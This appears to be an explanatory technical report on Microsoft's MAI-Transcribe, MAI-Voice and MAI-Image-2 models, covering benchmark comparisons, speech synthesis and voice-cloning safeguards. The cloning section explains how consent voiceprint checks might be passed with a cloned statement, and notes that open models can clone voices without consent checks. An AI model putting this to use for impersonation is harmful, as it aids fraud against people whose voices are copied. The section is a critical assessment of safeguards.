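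Rankings can change even between two English tests. In spring 2026, VentureBeat reported that a new model from the Canadian company Cohere led a ranking by Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, with an average WER of 5.42% against 5.83% for Scribe v2. On Artificial Analysis's November leaderboard, Scribe v2 beat Cohere's model by a much wider margin, 2.2% to 4.6%.

A model's accuracy also depends on how a company runs it. Anyone can download Whisper-large-v3 and offer it as a service, and the November leaderboard listed three such services with error rates of 4.1%, 4.5% and 10.1%. The best and worst of these differ by far more than Scribe v2 and MAI-Transcribe-1 do. Microsoft's result against Whisper therefore depends partly on how well Microsoft set Whisper up.

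On this evidence, MAI-Transcribe-1 was one of the best transcription models available in April 2026, though not the most accurate in English. It was perhaps the best single choice for a customer who needed many of its 25 languages. No public test from the launch measured its accuracy in noisy meetings in languages other than English.

### The later models

Microsoft's later models scored better on both tests. The FLEURS figures below come from Microsoft and the AA-WER figures from Artificial Analysis, each from around the time of release.

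| Model | Languages | FLEURS, all supported languages | FLEURS, 25 languages | AA-WER and rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-1 (April) | 25 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 3.0%, fourth |
| MAI-Transcribe-1.5 (June) | 43 | 4.9% | 3.7% | 2.4%, third |
| MAI-Transcribe-2 (September) | 60 | 5.2% | 3.4% | 2.0%, second |

The average error rate in the third column rose because Microsoft added harder languages, not because the models got worse. The 18 languages added in version 1.5 include Assamese, Odia, Kannada and Malayalam, which have much less recorded speech available for training than English or Spanish. Some of them also have very long words, and a single wrong letter makes the whole word count as an error.

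A short calculation shows the effect. Version 1.5 averaged 4.86% over 43 languages and 3.7% on what were presumably the original 25. For both to be true, the 18 new languages must have averaged about 6.5%:

$$\frac{43 \times 4.86 - 25 \times 3.7}{18} \approx 6.5$$

The same calculation for version 2 gives about 6.5% for the 35 languages outside the 25. The newer model was more accurate in the languages both models cover, but a customer who saw 3.9% in April and 5.2% in September might conclude that the older one was better. One company's average over 60 languages is likewise not comparable with another's over 25.

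The fourth column is the fairest comparison between versions. It shows the error rate falling from 3.9% to 3.4%, which removes about one error in eight. The comparison holds only if the "top 25 languages" on Microsoft AI's product page for version 2 are the same 25 as in April. Microsoft chose the languages by how much people use them in its products, so the list could have changed.

#### Improvement in English

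The AA-WER scores fell faster, from 3.0% to 2.0%, or 90 fewer errors per hour of speech. Some of that drop may be due to changes in scoring. Artificial Analysis changed its normalization rules in April and again in May to accept more harmless formatting differences, which lowers scores.

The size of this effect is uncertain. A description of a chart in Microsoft AI's June announcement gives version 1 an AA-WER of 2.6%, not 3.0%. If that is right, most of the apparent gain between version 1 and version 1.5 came from something other than the new model. But the description has obvious mistakes, including garbled product names. Scribe v2, Voxtral Small and Gemini 3.1 Pro each improved by only about 0.1 points between the launch and November, so the new rules alone probably don't explain a 0.4-point drop. Microsoft may also have updated version 1 after its release.

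Artificial Analysis' *Microsoft has released MAI-Transcribe-1.5* (2026) reports that version 1.5 had an error rate of 1.6% on the parliamentary clips, 2.0% on the voice agent scripts and 4.0% on the investor calls. At 150 words a minute, that is 144 errors per hour of parliamentary speech and 360 per hour of investor calls. Error rates differed more between types of recording than between any two of the leading models.

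The model ranked second and fourth on the two public datasets and fifth on the private one. This could be because it was tuned to public tests or because it is better at formal speech, and three datasets are too few to tell which.

24/7 Wall St.'s *Microsoft MAI-Transcribe-2 hits near-top accuracy* (2026) reproduced Artificial Analysis's result, which ranked version 2 second. By late November, Alibaba's Fun-Realtime-ASR-preview led with 1.7%, ElevenLabs' new Scribe v3 had overtaken version 2 with 1.9%, and version 2 was tied with a China Telecom model at 2.0%. Through November, none of Microsoft's models for finished recordings had ranked first on AA-WER at its release. In October, the company took first place on a separate leaderboard for live transcription with MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, for which 24/7 Wall St. reported a WER of 2.5%. That is 45 more errors per hour than the version for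 finished recordings, which can use later words to interpret earlier ones.

#### Claims of first place since April

Microsoft has claimed first place on FLEURS with every new version. In June its lead was fairly clear, with version 1.5 averaging a 4.86% error rate over 43 languages, against 5.53% for Scribe v2, 5.63% for Gemini Flash-Lite and 5.73% for OpenAI's model.

The September lead was smaller, at least over Google. 杨亮 (2026), in *微软最强转录 AI 模型*, for the Chinese technology site DoNews, reported averages over 60 languages both with and without telling the model which language to expect:

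| Model | Language given | Language detected by the model |
|---|---|---|
| MAI-Transcribe-2 | 5.2% | 5.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.3% | 5.8% |
| GPT-Transcribe | 10.4% | 10.6% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 22.8% | 23.5% |

When both models were given the language in advance, Microsoft's advantage over Google was one word in a thousand. The advantage was larger when the models had to detect the language, and that matters to a company that receives recordings in unknown languages. Microsoft AI emphasizes the results with automatic detection in its model card for version 2. Whisper's very high average error rate probably comes largely from a few languages in which it barely works.

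As in April, it is not entirely clear which Google model this was. According to the report on DoNews, it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, but Microsoft AI announced that version 2 beat Gemini 3.5 Transcribe. If it was Gemini 3.1 Pro, the April claim is also somewhat doubtful, because Microsoft left that model out of the April comparison, and a model that nearly matched version 2 on FLEURS might well have beaten version 1.

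Microsoft titled the September announcement "the fastest, most accurate and cheapest speech recognition model in the world", although it acknowledged second place on AA-WER in the same post. On its product page, Microsoft lists another first place on FLEURS, across 60 languages, for a later update, MAI-Transcribe-2.1. It compares the update with Scribe v2, not Scribe v3, which may not have been available when Microsoft ran the test, and gives no average for version 2.1.

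MAI-Transcribe-2.5, the December model, supports 65 languages. Microsoft called it "#1 on multilingual accuracy", a narrower claim than those it made in April and September.

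## How does MAI-Voice-1 generate speech, and how natural does it sound?

Unlike a transcript, synthetic speech can't be checked against a single correct answer, because a sentence can be read well in many ways. Testers therefore usually ask people which of two recordings they prefer. Microsoft published no such comparison for MAI-Voice-1 when the model debuted in August 2025 or when it was released to developers in April 2026. In a comparison that followed in June 2026, listeners preferred its successor by a wide margin.

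### From text to sound

Microsoft has not published the design of MAI-Voice-1, but most neural text-to-speech systems perform the same few steps in roughly the same order. The sentence "Dr. Reed read 22 pages yesterday" can serve as an example.

The system first converts abbreviations and numbers into words. "Dr." becomes "doctor", though in an address it could be "drive", and "22" becomes "twenty-two". The system may then convert the words into phonemes, the separate sounds of a language, which determines whether "read" rhymes with "bed" or "seed". Many recent models skip the phonemes and learn pronunciation directly from text paired with recordings.

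Next, an acoustic model predicts the sound in a compressed form. In many systems this is a spectrogram, the same kind of grid that Whisper takes as input. Other systems use audio tokens, each of which represents a short slice of sound, perhaps a fiftieth of a second. A model of this type often picks the tokens one at a time, much as a transcription decoder picks words:

$$P(a_t \mid a_{<t}, x, v)$$

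Here *a<sub>t</sub>* is the next audio token, *a<sub><t</sub>* is the tokens so far, *x* is the text and *v* is information about the voice.

A final network, often called a vocoder, turns the spectrogram or tokens into a sound wave. Microsoft's sample code for MAI-Voice-1 specifies 24,000 numbers per second of audio, so a five-second sentence takes 120,000. A spectrogram leaves out some of the wave's detail, which the vocoder has to fill in. A poor vocoder makes the voice buzz or sound metallic.

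Rhythm, pitch and emotion come mainly from the acoustic model. "You're leaving" is a statement if the pitch falls at the end and a question if it rises, and the words alone often don't show which is right. A model trained to predict the average of all the readings in its training data tends to sound flat, because the average of a rise and a fall is a level tone. A model that picks at random among the likely tokens avoids this, but sometimes produces an odd reading. Developers can also train a model on recordings labeled by emotion, so that customers can request a particular emotion.

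According to Microsoft's documentation, MAI-Voice-1 automatically adjusts emotion, pace and rhythm based on the text as a whole, and it also accepts instructions about emotion. The same page attributes the MAI-Voice family to "in-house speech foundation models" without explaining what those are. Microsoft AI's model card gives no architecture, size or training data, so it is unclear whether the model uses spectrograms or tokens.

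### Controlling the delivery

A developer who wants a particular delivery marks up the text with SSML tags. This example asks for excitement in one sentence only:

```xml
<voice name="en-us-Jasper:MAI-Voice-1">
  The judges called at noon.
  <mstts:express-as style="excitement">
    Our bakery won first prize!
  </mstts:express-as>
  <break time="400ms"/>
  We open again on Monday.
</voice>
```

The first and last sentences have no style tag, so the model chooses their tone from the text. The break tag adds a 0.4-second pause. A complete request wraps all of this in an outer tag that declares the language and the sets of tags in use. *Generate Speech with MAI-Voice-1*, Ganguly's tutorial on Microsoft's site for Foundry developers, lists a missing declaration as a cause of rejected requests. The Python example in Microsoft's documentation leaves out the declaration for emotion tags, so a developer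 who copies it may get an error.

The names of the styles are also uncertain. Microsoft's example uses "excitement", while Ganguly uses "excited", "calm" and "empathetic" and warns that the available styles depend on the voice. A developer would have to try the names and listen to the output to find out which ones work.

The licensed library for MAI-Voice-1 has six voices, all American: Jasper, June, Grant, Iris, Reed and Joy. Microsoft recommends Reed and Joy only for general conversation and the other four for emotional styles. It holds the commercial rights to all six, so customers do not have to negotiate with the actors.

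Developers can also use SSML to change the speed, pitch and volume of a passage. Ganguly advises using these settings sparingly, because combining them makes speech sound robotic. This is probably because the model has already matched rhythm and pitch to each other, and manually changing one disrupts that match.

MAI-Voice-2, the successor released in June, has more complete controls. Microsoft's documentation lists 46 voices, many with 18 styles that include "jealous", "embarrassed" and "whispering", and developers can set the strength of a style. The eight Hungarian and Romanian voices have no listed styles, although Microsoft AI wrote at the launch that it supported a range of expression in every language the model covers.

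### Audiobooks and dialogue

Microsoft AI recommends MAI-Voice-1 for audiobooks, lectures and podcasts, but has published no measurement of how steady the voice stays over a long recording, such as a comparison of the first and last minutes.

For narration longer than about five minutes, Ganguly recommends Azure's batch service, which accepts a long text and later returns an audio file. The alternative is to split the text at sentence endings into pieces of less than 5 kilobytes, generate each one separately and join the recordings. A full audiobook, which Ganguly estimates at about 500,000 characters, would take at least 100 requests this way. The pace or mood may change audibly at a join, because the model generates each piece without context from the previous one. According to Microsoft's Foundry catalog entry *MAI-Voice-2*, the next model also works in pieces but carries context from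 one to the next.

Microsoft's own products had features that developers did not get. In August 2025, Microsoft AI described MAI-Voice-1 as suitable for recordings with one speaker or several, and its demonstration scripts included an argument between a cowboy and a technology enthusiast. But the catalog entry for developers, Microsoft's *MAI-Voice-1*, lists single-speaker speech, with support for several speakers to follow "soon". A developer could still generate each character's lines in a different voice and edit them together, but the characters would not respond to each other's tone, which is much of what makes a dialogue convincing. MAI-Voice-2 added generation with several speakers.

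### A minute of audio in one second

Microsoft says MAI-Voice-1 generates a minute of audio in about one second on a single GPU. This is hard to check because GPUs differ greatly in speed, and neither the August 2025 announcement nor Suleyman's April post names the GPU or describes the test.

The claim is about throughput, the amount of audio the model produces per second of computing. Throughput matters most to someone making an audiobook, who would not care whether the first word was ready after a twentieth of a second or after five seconds. At Ganguly's estimate of 800 characters per minute for natural speech, a 500,000-character book lasts more than ten hours. If Microsoft's figure is right and holds for long texts, one GPU could generate it in about ten minutes.

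A caller talking to a phone agent notices latency, the delay before the first sound. People in conversation typically leave about a fifth of a second between turns, so a pause of a second or more feels slow. Throughput matters to the company running the agent, because a GPU that generates 60 seconds of speech per second could in theory keep 60 agents talking at once.

High throughput does not guarantee low latency. At the claimed speed, a model that sends nothing until it has finished the whole recording would take about 0.08 seconds to deliver a five-second reply, but one second to deliver a one-minute explanation. A streaming model can send the first words while it generates the rest, so the delay before speech starts depends much less on the length of the reply.

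Microsoft's promotional page *MAI-Voice-1* gives a separate latency figure of under 100 milliseconds, which would be fast enough for a phone call, and describes the model as suitable for streaming. The figure applies to the Azure Speech SDK, a programming kit in which Ganguly found a serious fault. With some Foundry addresses, the kit reported success but returned no audio. Ganguly's code works around this by resending the text through a simpler interface and waiting for the finished file, which is acceptable for narration but adds a delay to a live conversation.

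### Separate models for quality and speed

Microsoft AI's *MAI-Voice-2 Model Card* (2026) says, under out-of-scope uses, that the model puts naturalness and expressiveness ahead of "latency-critical scenarios". But the same card recommends it for call centers, where latency is usually critical. Microsoft was also integrating the model into Dynamics 365 Contact Center, its call-center software, according to Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI-Voice-2* (2026).

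Microsoft AI's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* reports that MAI-Voice-2-Flash was powering that software by 23 July 2026. Microsoft described Flash as twice as fast as MAI-Voice-2. It updated both versions in October, and Microsoft AI's *MAI Voice 2.1* gives latency figures for each.

| Model | Release | Languages | Latency, according to Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI-Voice-1 | August 2025 (April 2026 for developers) | 1 | Under 100 ms |
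| MAI-Voice-2 | 2 June 2026 | 15 | Not given |
| MAI-Voice-2-Flash | 23 July 2026 | 15 | Not given |
| MAI-Voice-2.1 | 1 October 2026 | 23 | About 550 ms |
| MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash | 1 October 2026 | 23 | About 45 ms |

The October figures cover only the model's own processing, and Microsoft may have measured MAI-Voice-1 differently. If the figures are roughly comparable, the high-quality model now takes more than five times as long to start speaking as MAI-Voice-1 did in April.

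The choice between the two October models makes a clear difference on phone calls. MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming takes about 0.13 seconds to finish its transcript after the caller stops talking. Adding MAI-Voice-2.1 brings the total to 0.68 seconds, while adding Flash brings it to about 0.18. Neither total includes the language model that composes the reply. In a November post on voice agents, Microsoft (2026) says a slow answer to a billing question could also come from the language model or the billing system lookup, and a faster voice model would not shorten either delay.

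MAI-Voice-1 spoke only English. MAI-Voice-2 added 14 languages, including Hindi, Korean and Turkish, and can switch between Hindi and English or Spanish and English within a sentence. Version 2.1 added eight more, including Polish, Swedish and Vietnamese. 李 reported that a single voice can now speak different languages with a local accent in each, so a company does not need a new voice for every market. Microsoft lists Japanese in the catalog entry for MAI-Voice-2, but not in that model's launch list or among the 23 languages of version 2.1.

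### How good did MAI-Voice-1 sound?

A PhoneArena reporter who tried MAI-Voice-1 at its debut called the audio "almost impossible to tell apart from a real person talking" (*Microsoft just launched two new AI models that will make you paranoid*). But this was one person's impression, and the reporter already knew the voice was synthetic. The version in the Foundry catalog is dated 18 December 2025, so developers may have received a somewhat different model from the one reviewed.

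Blind votes are better evidence. For Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard*, listeners hear two models read the same text and choose the one that sounds more natural. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the firm converts the votes into Elo scores with a Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical method for paired contests. On the usual Elo scale, the chance that listeners prefer model A to model B depends only on the gap between their scores, *R<sub>A</sub>* and *R<sub>B</sub>*:

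$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}$$

In June 2026, the leaderboard had 71 models. Inworld's Realtime TTS 1.5 Max led with 1208 points, and the top five included models from Google and ElevenLabs but none from Microsoft, so MAI-Voice-1 either ranked lower or was not listed. The fifth model had 1164 points and would still win about 44% of its contests with the leader, so missing the top five does not by itself mean that a model sounds bad.

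In Microsoft's own June test, listeners preferred MAI-Voice-2 to MAI-Voice-1 in 72.1% of 2,500 comparisons, a gap of about 165 Elo points. On the leaderboard, 152 points separated first place from Kokoro 82M, a small open model and the cheapest one listed. The two tests used different listeners and texts, so the results can't be used to rank MAI-Voice-1 on the leaderboard. They suggest, though, that the model had a good deal of room for improvement two months after Microsoft promoted it as "better" than competitors' models.

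Microsoft reports on another page, *MAI-Voice-2*, that the listeners cited clearer articulation, more natural pacing and higher audio fidelity. MAI-Voice-1 was presumably weaker in all three. None of them is mainly about emotion, which Microsoft emphasized most when it introduced the model.

### Comparisons with human recordings

Microsoft also compared MAI-Voice-2 with recordings of real people. Averaged over 11 languages, 45.5% of responses favored the model, 44% favored the human and 10.5% were ties. The model led by about 33 of 2,222 responses, a gap that chance could easily produce. The result is best read as a draw, which is impressive against human speech. But it is an average, with only about 200 responses per language, and Microsoft did not publish the results for each language. Listeners can also prefer a voice they recognize as synthetic, perhaps because it is clearer.

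Microsoft also reported two results for the October models. Listeners preferred version 2.1 to version 2 in 58.9% of 5,032 judgments, a smaller improvement than the previous one but too large to be due to chance. In what Microsoft called a "4,000-listener Turing Test", 50.3% rated the synthetic voice as equally or more human-like than human recordings, and the other 49.7% rated the recordings as more human-like.

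That 50.3% counts every tie in Microsoft's favor, so it does not show another draw. If ties were as common as in June, about 40% of listeners found the synthetic voice more human-like, against almost 50% for the real one. The June result for MAI-Voice-2 would have been 56% if counted the same way. This does not mean that the newer model is worse, because the October test asked a different question and pooled version 2.1 with Flash, which may have lowered the score.

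The product page for version 2.1 also claims that "Two in three listeners picked a synthetic voice as the real one." The claim appears above a quiz in which visitors pick the recording they think is real. Microsoft does not state the number of listeners, the languages used or what the recordings were. It also does not say how many recordings each listener could choose from, and the meaning of the result depends on that number.

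If listeners heard one real and one synthetic recording, random guessing would pick the synthetic one half of the time. Two in three would then mean that the synthetic voice sounded more real than the human one, a much stronger result than the 50.3% on the same page. If listeners heard one real recording and two synthetic ones, random guessing would pick a synthetic one two times in three. The phrase "a synthetic voice" fits this second design slightly better. In that case, the claim would mean only that listeners did no better than chance, which is still a good result for a synthetic voice and roughly what the June test found.

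## How are custom voices made, and what limits their misuse?

MAI-Voice-1 can imitate a particular person's voice from a short recording, which Microsoft AI calls voice prompting. Developers need Microsoft's approval to use it, and they do so through Personal Voice, an Azure feature that dates from 2023. Microsoft's stated checks are stricter than those at most of the voice-cloning services that the nonprofit Consumer Reports examined in 2025. But nobody seems to have published an independent test of Microsoft's checks, and a fraudster can clone a voice with other tools.

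### From hours of recordings to a few seconds

Copying a particular voice traditionally took 10,000 or more recorded lines, according to Microsoft. Later systems need much less speech because they start with a model already trained on many speakers and train it further on one. Azure still offers this method as "professional voice". According to Microsoft's overview of its custom voices, it takes about 30 minutes to three hours of speech and 20 to 40 hours of computing. Personal Voice takes one minute of speech and less than five seconds of processing.

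Voice prompting is quick because it requires no training on the new speaker. *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) described an early version, Microsoft's VALL-E, which could imitate a speaker it hadn't been trained on from three seconds of speech.

VALL-E first converts the recording into audio tokens. It divides each second into 75 slices and describes each slice with eight numbers, each pointing to one of 1,024 entries in a learned table. A three-second sample becomes 1,800 numbers, or a little over 2 kilobytes. The first number in each slice matters most for reconstructing the sound, and the other seven add progressively finer detail.

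The model then continues the sample as if it were the beginning of a longer recording. It receives the phonemes of the sample and of the new text, followed by the sample's tokens, and predicts the tokens that come next. Like other token-based speech models, it generates the first number in each slice one slice at a time, using the sample's tokens as its information about the voice.

A second network fills in the other seven numbers, again with the sample as a guide, and a decoder turns the result into sound.

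VALL-E keeps the speaker's voice because it learned from 60,000 hours of English recordings by more than 7,000 people, in which the person who starts a sentence nearly always finishes it. The most probable continuation of a voice is therefore the same voice. The model can also continue the emotion and acoustics of a sample, so an angry sample from an echoing room can produce angry speech with an echo.

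Listeners rated VALL-E's speech about as natural as the human recordings on one of two public datasets. *VALL-E 2* (2024) describes a follow-up system, the first of this kind whose developers claimed human parity.

Microsoft has not said whether MAI-Voice-1 works like VALL-E. According to Microsoft's documentation, Personal Voice needs no transcript of the sample and stores the speaker's characteristics in a reusable profile. This suggests that it may use a summary of the voice, whereas VALL-E continues a recording. But Microsoft wrote much of this documentation for older models, so it is weak evidence about MAI-Voice-1.

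### How long should the sample be?

Microsoft has given different lengths for the speech sample needed to create a personal voice. *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (Liao, 2023), which announced the feature, specified at least 60 seconds of clean speech. Microsoft's current upload instructions, *Get a speaker profile ID for the personal voice*, specify 5 to 90 seconds.

| Model or feature | Source | Length of sample |
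|---|---|---|
| Personal Voice, 2023 | Liao | At least 60 seconds |
| Personal Voice, current instructions | Microsoft | 5–90 seconds |
| MAI-Voice-1 | Microsoft AI's model card | "Few seconds", up to 120 |
| MAI-Voice-1 | Moneypenny | 10 seconds |
| MAI-Voice-2 | Microsoft AI's model card | 5–60 seconds |
| MAI-Voice-2 | Microsoft's documentation | 10–120 seconds |
| MAI-Voice-2.1 | Microsoft AI's product page | 5 seconds |

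The three April figures for MAI-Voice-1 are compatible if a few seconds is enough, 10 seconds is a typical sample and 120 seconds is the maximum. The 90-second limit in the upload instructions is harder to reconcile with them, and the service might reject a two-minute file. A sample of 10 to 60 seconds falls within every range that Microsoft currently gives for the MAI models.

No published test shows how the length of the voice sample affects MAI-Voice-1, but researchers have tested other models. In *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models with a Single Zero-Initialised Layer* (2026), the likeness improved until the sample reached about 4 seconds and then leveled off. In *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026), listeners' average rating for likeness rose from 3.87 with a 2-second sample to 4.02 with a 6-second sample, and barely rose further with 8 seconds.

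Longer samples helped a Turkish model from the company PatientDesk AI, but only up to a point. In *Alania-2* (2026), the company reports a similarity score of 0.56 with 5 seconds of audio and 0.64 to 0.67 with 20 to 30 seconds, where 1 would be a perfect match. With 60 seconds, the model got almost half of the characters wrong. It also skipped 29% to 49% of the words when background noise was only 12 decibels quieter than the speech.

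A person's way of talking takes a longer recording to capture than their timbre, the basic sound of their voice. *Long-Prompt Zero-Shot TTS* (2026) describes a model that accepts samples of 30 seconds to 30 minutes. As the sample grew to about 10 minutes, the model's rhythm, emphasis and intonation generally came closer to the speaker's, while the likeness in timbre barely changed. A 10-second sample may therefore produce a voice that friends recognize but doesn't pause or stress words quite as the speaker does. For MAI-Voice-1, 20 to 30 seconds of clean speech seems a sensible length to try first.

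### From application to finished voice

A customer who wants to clone a voice with MAI-Voice-1 goes through six steps:

1. The customer applies through Microsoft's Limited Access program, which covers features that Microsoft considers too risky to open to everyone, and states the intended use.
2. Microsoft decides whether to approve the customer and the use. According to Microsoft (2026), only companies that work directly with its account teams are eligible for custom voices.
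3. The speaker records a consent statement. They give their name and confirm that they know a named company will use recordings of them to make "a synthetic version of my voice".
4. The customer uploads a voice sample or has the speaker record one in Microsoft's portal, and links it to the consent statement.
5. The service creates a voice profile and returns an ID for it.
6. The customer sends text with that ID in an SSML tag, and MAI-Voice-1 reads the text in the speaker's voice.

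The second step excludes most developers. Microsoft says it cannot accept requests from companies to be managed by its account teams. A small audiobook publisher could therefore be denied access even with a willing narrator and a signed contract.

Approved customers also can't use the voice however they like. Microsoft's transparency note, in a version from 2025, allows four uses of Personal Voice:

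- apps in which the customer controls what the voice says and users cannot share the audio
- dubbing for entertainment
- business content such as marketing and internal messages
- video translation

Microsoft AI's model card for MAI-Voice-1 lists a broader range of uses, including speech aids for people with impairments and blogs read in the writer's own voice. Neither fits the four permitted uses well. Someone losing their voice to illness would want the custom voice to speak anything they type, but the note excludes apps in which the voice reads open-ended text. Microsoft may have widened the rules since, or the card's list may cover every kind of voice, including ready-made ones.

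### Checking that the consent is real

The consent statement is only useful if the same person speaks in both the statement and the sample. Otherwise a customer could read the statement aloud and upload a recording of someone else.

Microsoft's privacy page describes two checks. The company may transcribe the statement to confirm that it matches the required wording. It may also compare a voiceprint from the statement with one from the sample, to establish with "reasonable confidence" that they belong to the same speaker. A voiceprint is a list of numbers that describes a voice. A common way to compare two of them, *u* and *v*, is:

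$$\text{similarity} = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}$$

The service accepts the pair if the result is above a threshold. Raising the threshold keeps out more impostors but also rejects more honest speakers, such as those who have a cold or are using a different microphone.

It is unclear whether Microsoft checks every voice. Its privacy page says only that it "may" do so, though that wording could be legal caution. Its instructions for recording consent are firmer, saying that the recorded statement is used to verify the speaker. For an older custom voice feature, Microsoft's *Are you talking to me?* said the voice comparison had to succeed before training could begin.

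Microsoft publishes no error rates, but PatientDesk AI publishes them for a similar check on its more exact clones. At a threshold of 0.45, the check wrongly rejected 0.5% of genuine readings and accepted 0.45% of mismatched pairs. These are rough estimates because the company tested only 13 speakers.

Such a check may be much worse at rejecting a good clone than at rejecting a different person. PatientDesk AI's ordinary clones had an average similarity of about 0.65 to real recordings of the same speakers. If the consent check uses the same measure, as seems likely, the average clone would pass it easily. Someone could make a fake consent statement with one company's tool and submit it to another. PatientDesk AI asks speakers to read a random sentence within 15 minutes and blocks its own service from generating that sentence, but it can't stop other companies' services from generating it.

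Microsoft's required statement includes the speaker's name and the company's name, so an attacker is unlikely to find it in an old interview. But the rest of the wording is public, and customers may upload a statement recorded in advance. Microsoft would have to rely on its screening of customers, or on detection software it hasn't described, to stop someone from submitting a statement made with a cloned voice.

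The rules are tighter for apps that let the public clone their own voices. Microsoft's code of conduct requires those apps to reject existing recordings and to give users a new script each time they record a sample. The 2025 transparency note, however, lets customers use video translation without submitting audio consent. Customers must still control who can use the voices, but Microsoft has no recorded statement to compare with the speakers in the video.

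### Watermarks and forbidden uses

Microsoft adds a watermark to speech from Personal Voice. It introduced the technique in 2022 to help developers identify synthetic speech, and Liao wrote that Personal Voice had it from the start. The watermark identifies both the service and the particular voice, so an investigator could in principle trace a suspicious recording to a customer. The documentation for MAI-Voice-1 doesn't mention watermarks, but cloned voices presumably have them because they go through Personal Voice.

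Only eligible customers can request the detection tool, so a person who gets a strange call from a relative cannot use it to check the call. A missing watermark also doesn't prove that a voice is real, since another service could have generated it. Researchers testing other audio watermarks have generally found that some kinds of compression or re-encoding can make them unreadable. Microsoft has published no comparable results for its own watermark.

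The code of conduct, last revised in April 2025, bans:

- impersonating anyone without their explicit consent
- simulating the voice of a politician or government official, even with consent
- deceiving people in a harmful way, including through unsolicited phone calls
- looking for watermarks in order to remove or alter them

Customers must also disclose that a voice is synthetic. The ban on politicians' voices is unusually strict, since it would stop a mayor from using a clone of their own voice to read out bus timetables, but it saves Microsoft from judging which political messages are genuine.

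Microsoft can withdraw access from customers who break these rules, but it has limited ability to detect violations. According to the privacy page, it stores neither the text nor the audio when a customer generates speech in real time. This protects customers' privacy, but it also means Microsoft can't review what a voice said and would often depend on complaints and on recordings that other people kept.

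### How serious is the threat?

Criminals were using cloned voices well before MAI-Voice-1. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) cites a British energy company that lost $243,000 in 2019 to a caller using a clone of the voice of its parent company's chief executive. In 2024, robocalls imitating Joe Biden's voice targeted voters during the US primaries. In Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025), an executive at Pindrop, which sells fraud detection tools, said that the pace of the scams and the believability of the voices had changed fundamentally. Pindrop has an interest in that message, but the listening studies support the claim about believability.

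Sun and colleagues describe an experiment in which listeners correctly identified fake speech about 73% of the time, and hearing examples first helped only slightly. In a 2025 study of clones from a commercial service, listeners judged the clone and the real speaker to be the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they answered correctly about 60% of the time, not far above the 50% expected from guessing. A worried parent listening over a bad phone line would probably be correct less often.

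Detection software doesn't solve the problem either. Sun and colleagues write that detecting fake voices lags behind detecting fake images and video. In one comparison they cite, people recognized genuine human speech more reliably than several detection models did. A bank using such a model would sometimes mistake real customers for impostors.

Preventing unauthorized cloning is therefore attractive, but in 2025 many companies did little to prevent it. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* found that four of the six took no basic steps against it. IT Brew (2025) reported that ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked the investigators only to tick a box, or make a similar declaration, that they had the right to use the voice. Descript required a recorded consent statement, which Consumer Reports considered easy to bypass. Resemble AI's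 safeguards were also somewhat better, but not reliable.

In testimony to the US Senate, Consumer Reports also criticized services for not collecting identifying information about the people who made clones. Microsoft was not among the six companies, but it would probably have compared well because it requires a consent script and reviews each customer. Descript's result is still cause for concern, since Microsoft's procedure also relies heavily on a recorded statement.

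### Does restricting access help?

The main argument for Microsoft's approach is that it screens customers. A scammer who wants to call hundreds of older people is unlikely to have a Microsoft account manager. A large company that has one is bound by a contract, has a reputation to protect and can be traced through its billing address. Its cloned voices also carry a mark that can identify them. Even if the voice comparison is easy to fool, few people who would want to fool it get that far.

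Scammers can use other tools instead. VoxCPM2, an openly released model, can clone a voice from a short recording. Its 2.3 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) take up less than 5 gigabytes at two bytes each, so it should fit on a good gaming computer. Nobody reviews the user's purpose, and a user who controls the software can leave out any consent check or watermark. Running VoxCPM2 takes some technical skill, which the services that Consumer Reports examined didn't require.

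Both arguments seem right. Microsoft's restrictions probably make its service a poor tool for fraud but do little to reduce total fraud as long as easy alternatives exist. They also exclude small businesses and people with speech impairments along with scammers. That exclusion would be easier to justify if Microsoft published how often its consent check fails.

### What changed with MAI-Voice-2

The access rules stayed almost the same when Microsoft AI released MAI-Voice-2 in June 2026. The new model card lists the same steps as before, from the application to the recorded consent.

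The MAI models' cloned voices were no longer limited to English, but Personal Voice's older models could already speak about 100 languages. The gains in realism and speed matter more for misuse. Both October models accept voice samples, and MAI-Voice-2.1-Flash is fast enough for an approved customer to use a cloned voice in a live phone call without an obvious pause from the voice model.

Microsoft's description of the safeguards also became more confident. Microsoft AI's product page for version 2.1 refers to "built-in guardrails ensuring only authorized, consented voices can be used". On the privacy page, Microsoft claims only "reasonable confidence" that two recordings match, which is probably more accurate.

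## How does MAI-Image-2 make pictures, and what was it trained on?

Microsoft has published more about how MAI-Image-2 works than about either speech model. MAI-Image-2 is a diffusion model, which starts with random noise and turns it into a picture in small steps. Microsoft trained it on more than a billion images, some of them from the open web, but has not named the websites.

### Learning the way from noise to image

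A digital picture is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A picture of 1024 by 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million of these numbers. Replacing them all with random numbers would make the picture look like static on an old television.

Developers train a diffusion model by adding noise to real pictures and having a neural network try to remove it. They can measure how well the network does by comparing its output with the originals. After enough training, the network can start from pure noise and produce a new picture.

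MAI-Image-2 learned to do this through flow matching, a training method from *Flow Matching for Generative Modeling* (Lipman, Chen and colleagues, 2022). The network receives a mixture of noise and image and predicts the direction in which each number should move to reach the image. In the most common version, the mixture follows a straight line, which *Flow Matching Policy Optimization with Mirror Descent and Entropy Constraints* (2026) writes as:

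$$x_t = (1 - t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1$$

Here *x<sub>0</sub>* is the noise, *x<sub>1</sub>* is the image and *t* runs from 0 (all noise) to 1 (all image). On a straight line at constant speed, the correct direction is the same at every point, namely the image minus the noise. Training reduces the squared difference between that direction and the network's prediction *v<sub>θ</sub>*, averaged over many images, noise samples and values of *t*:

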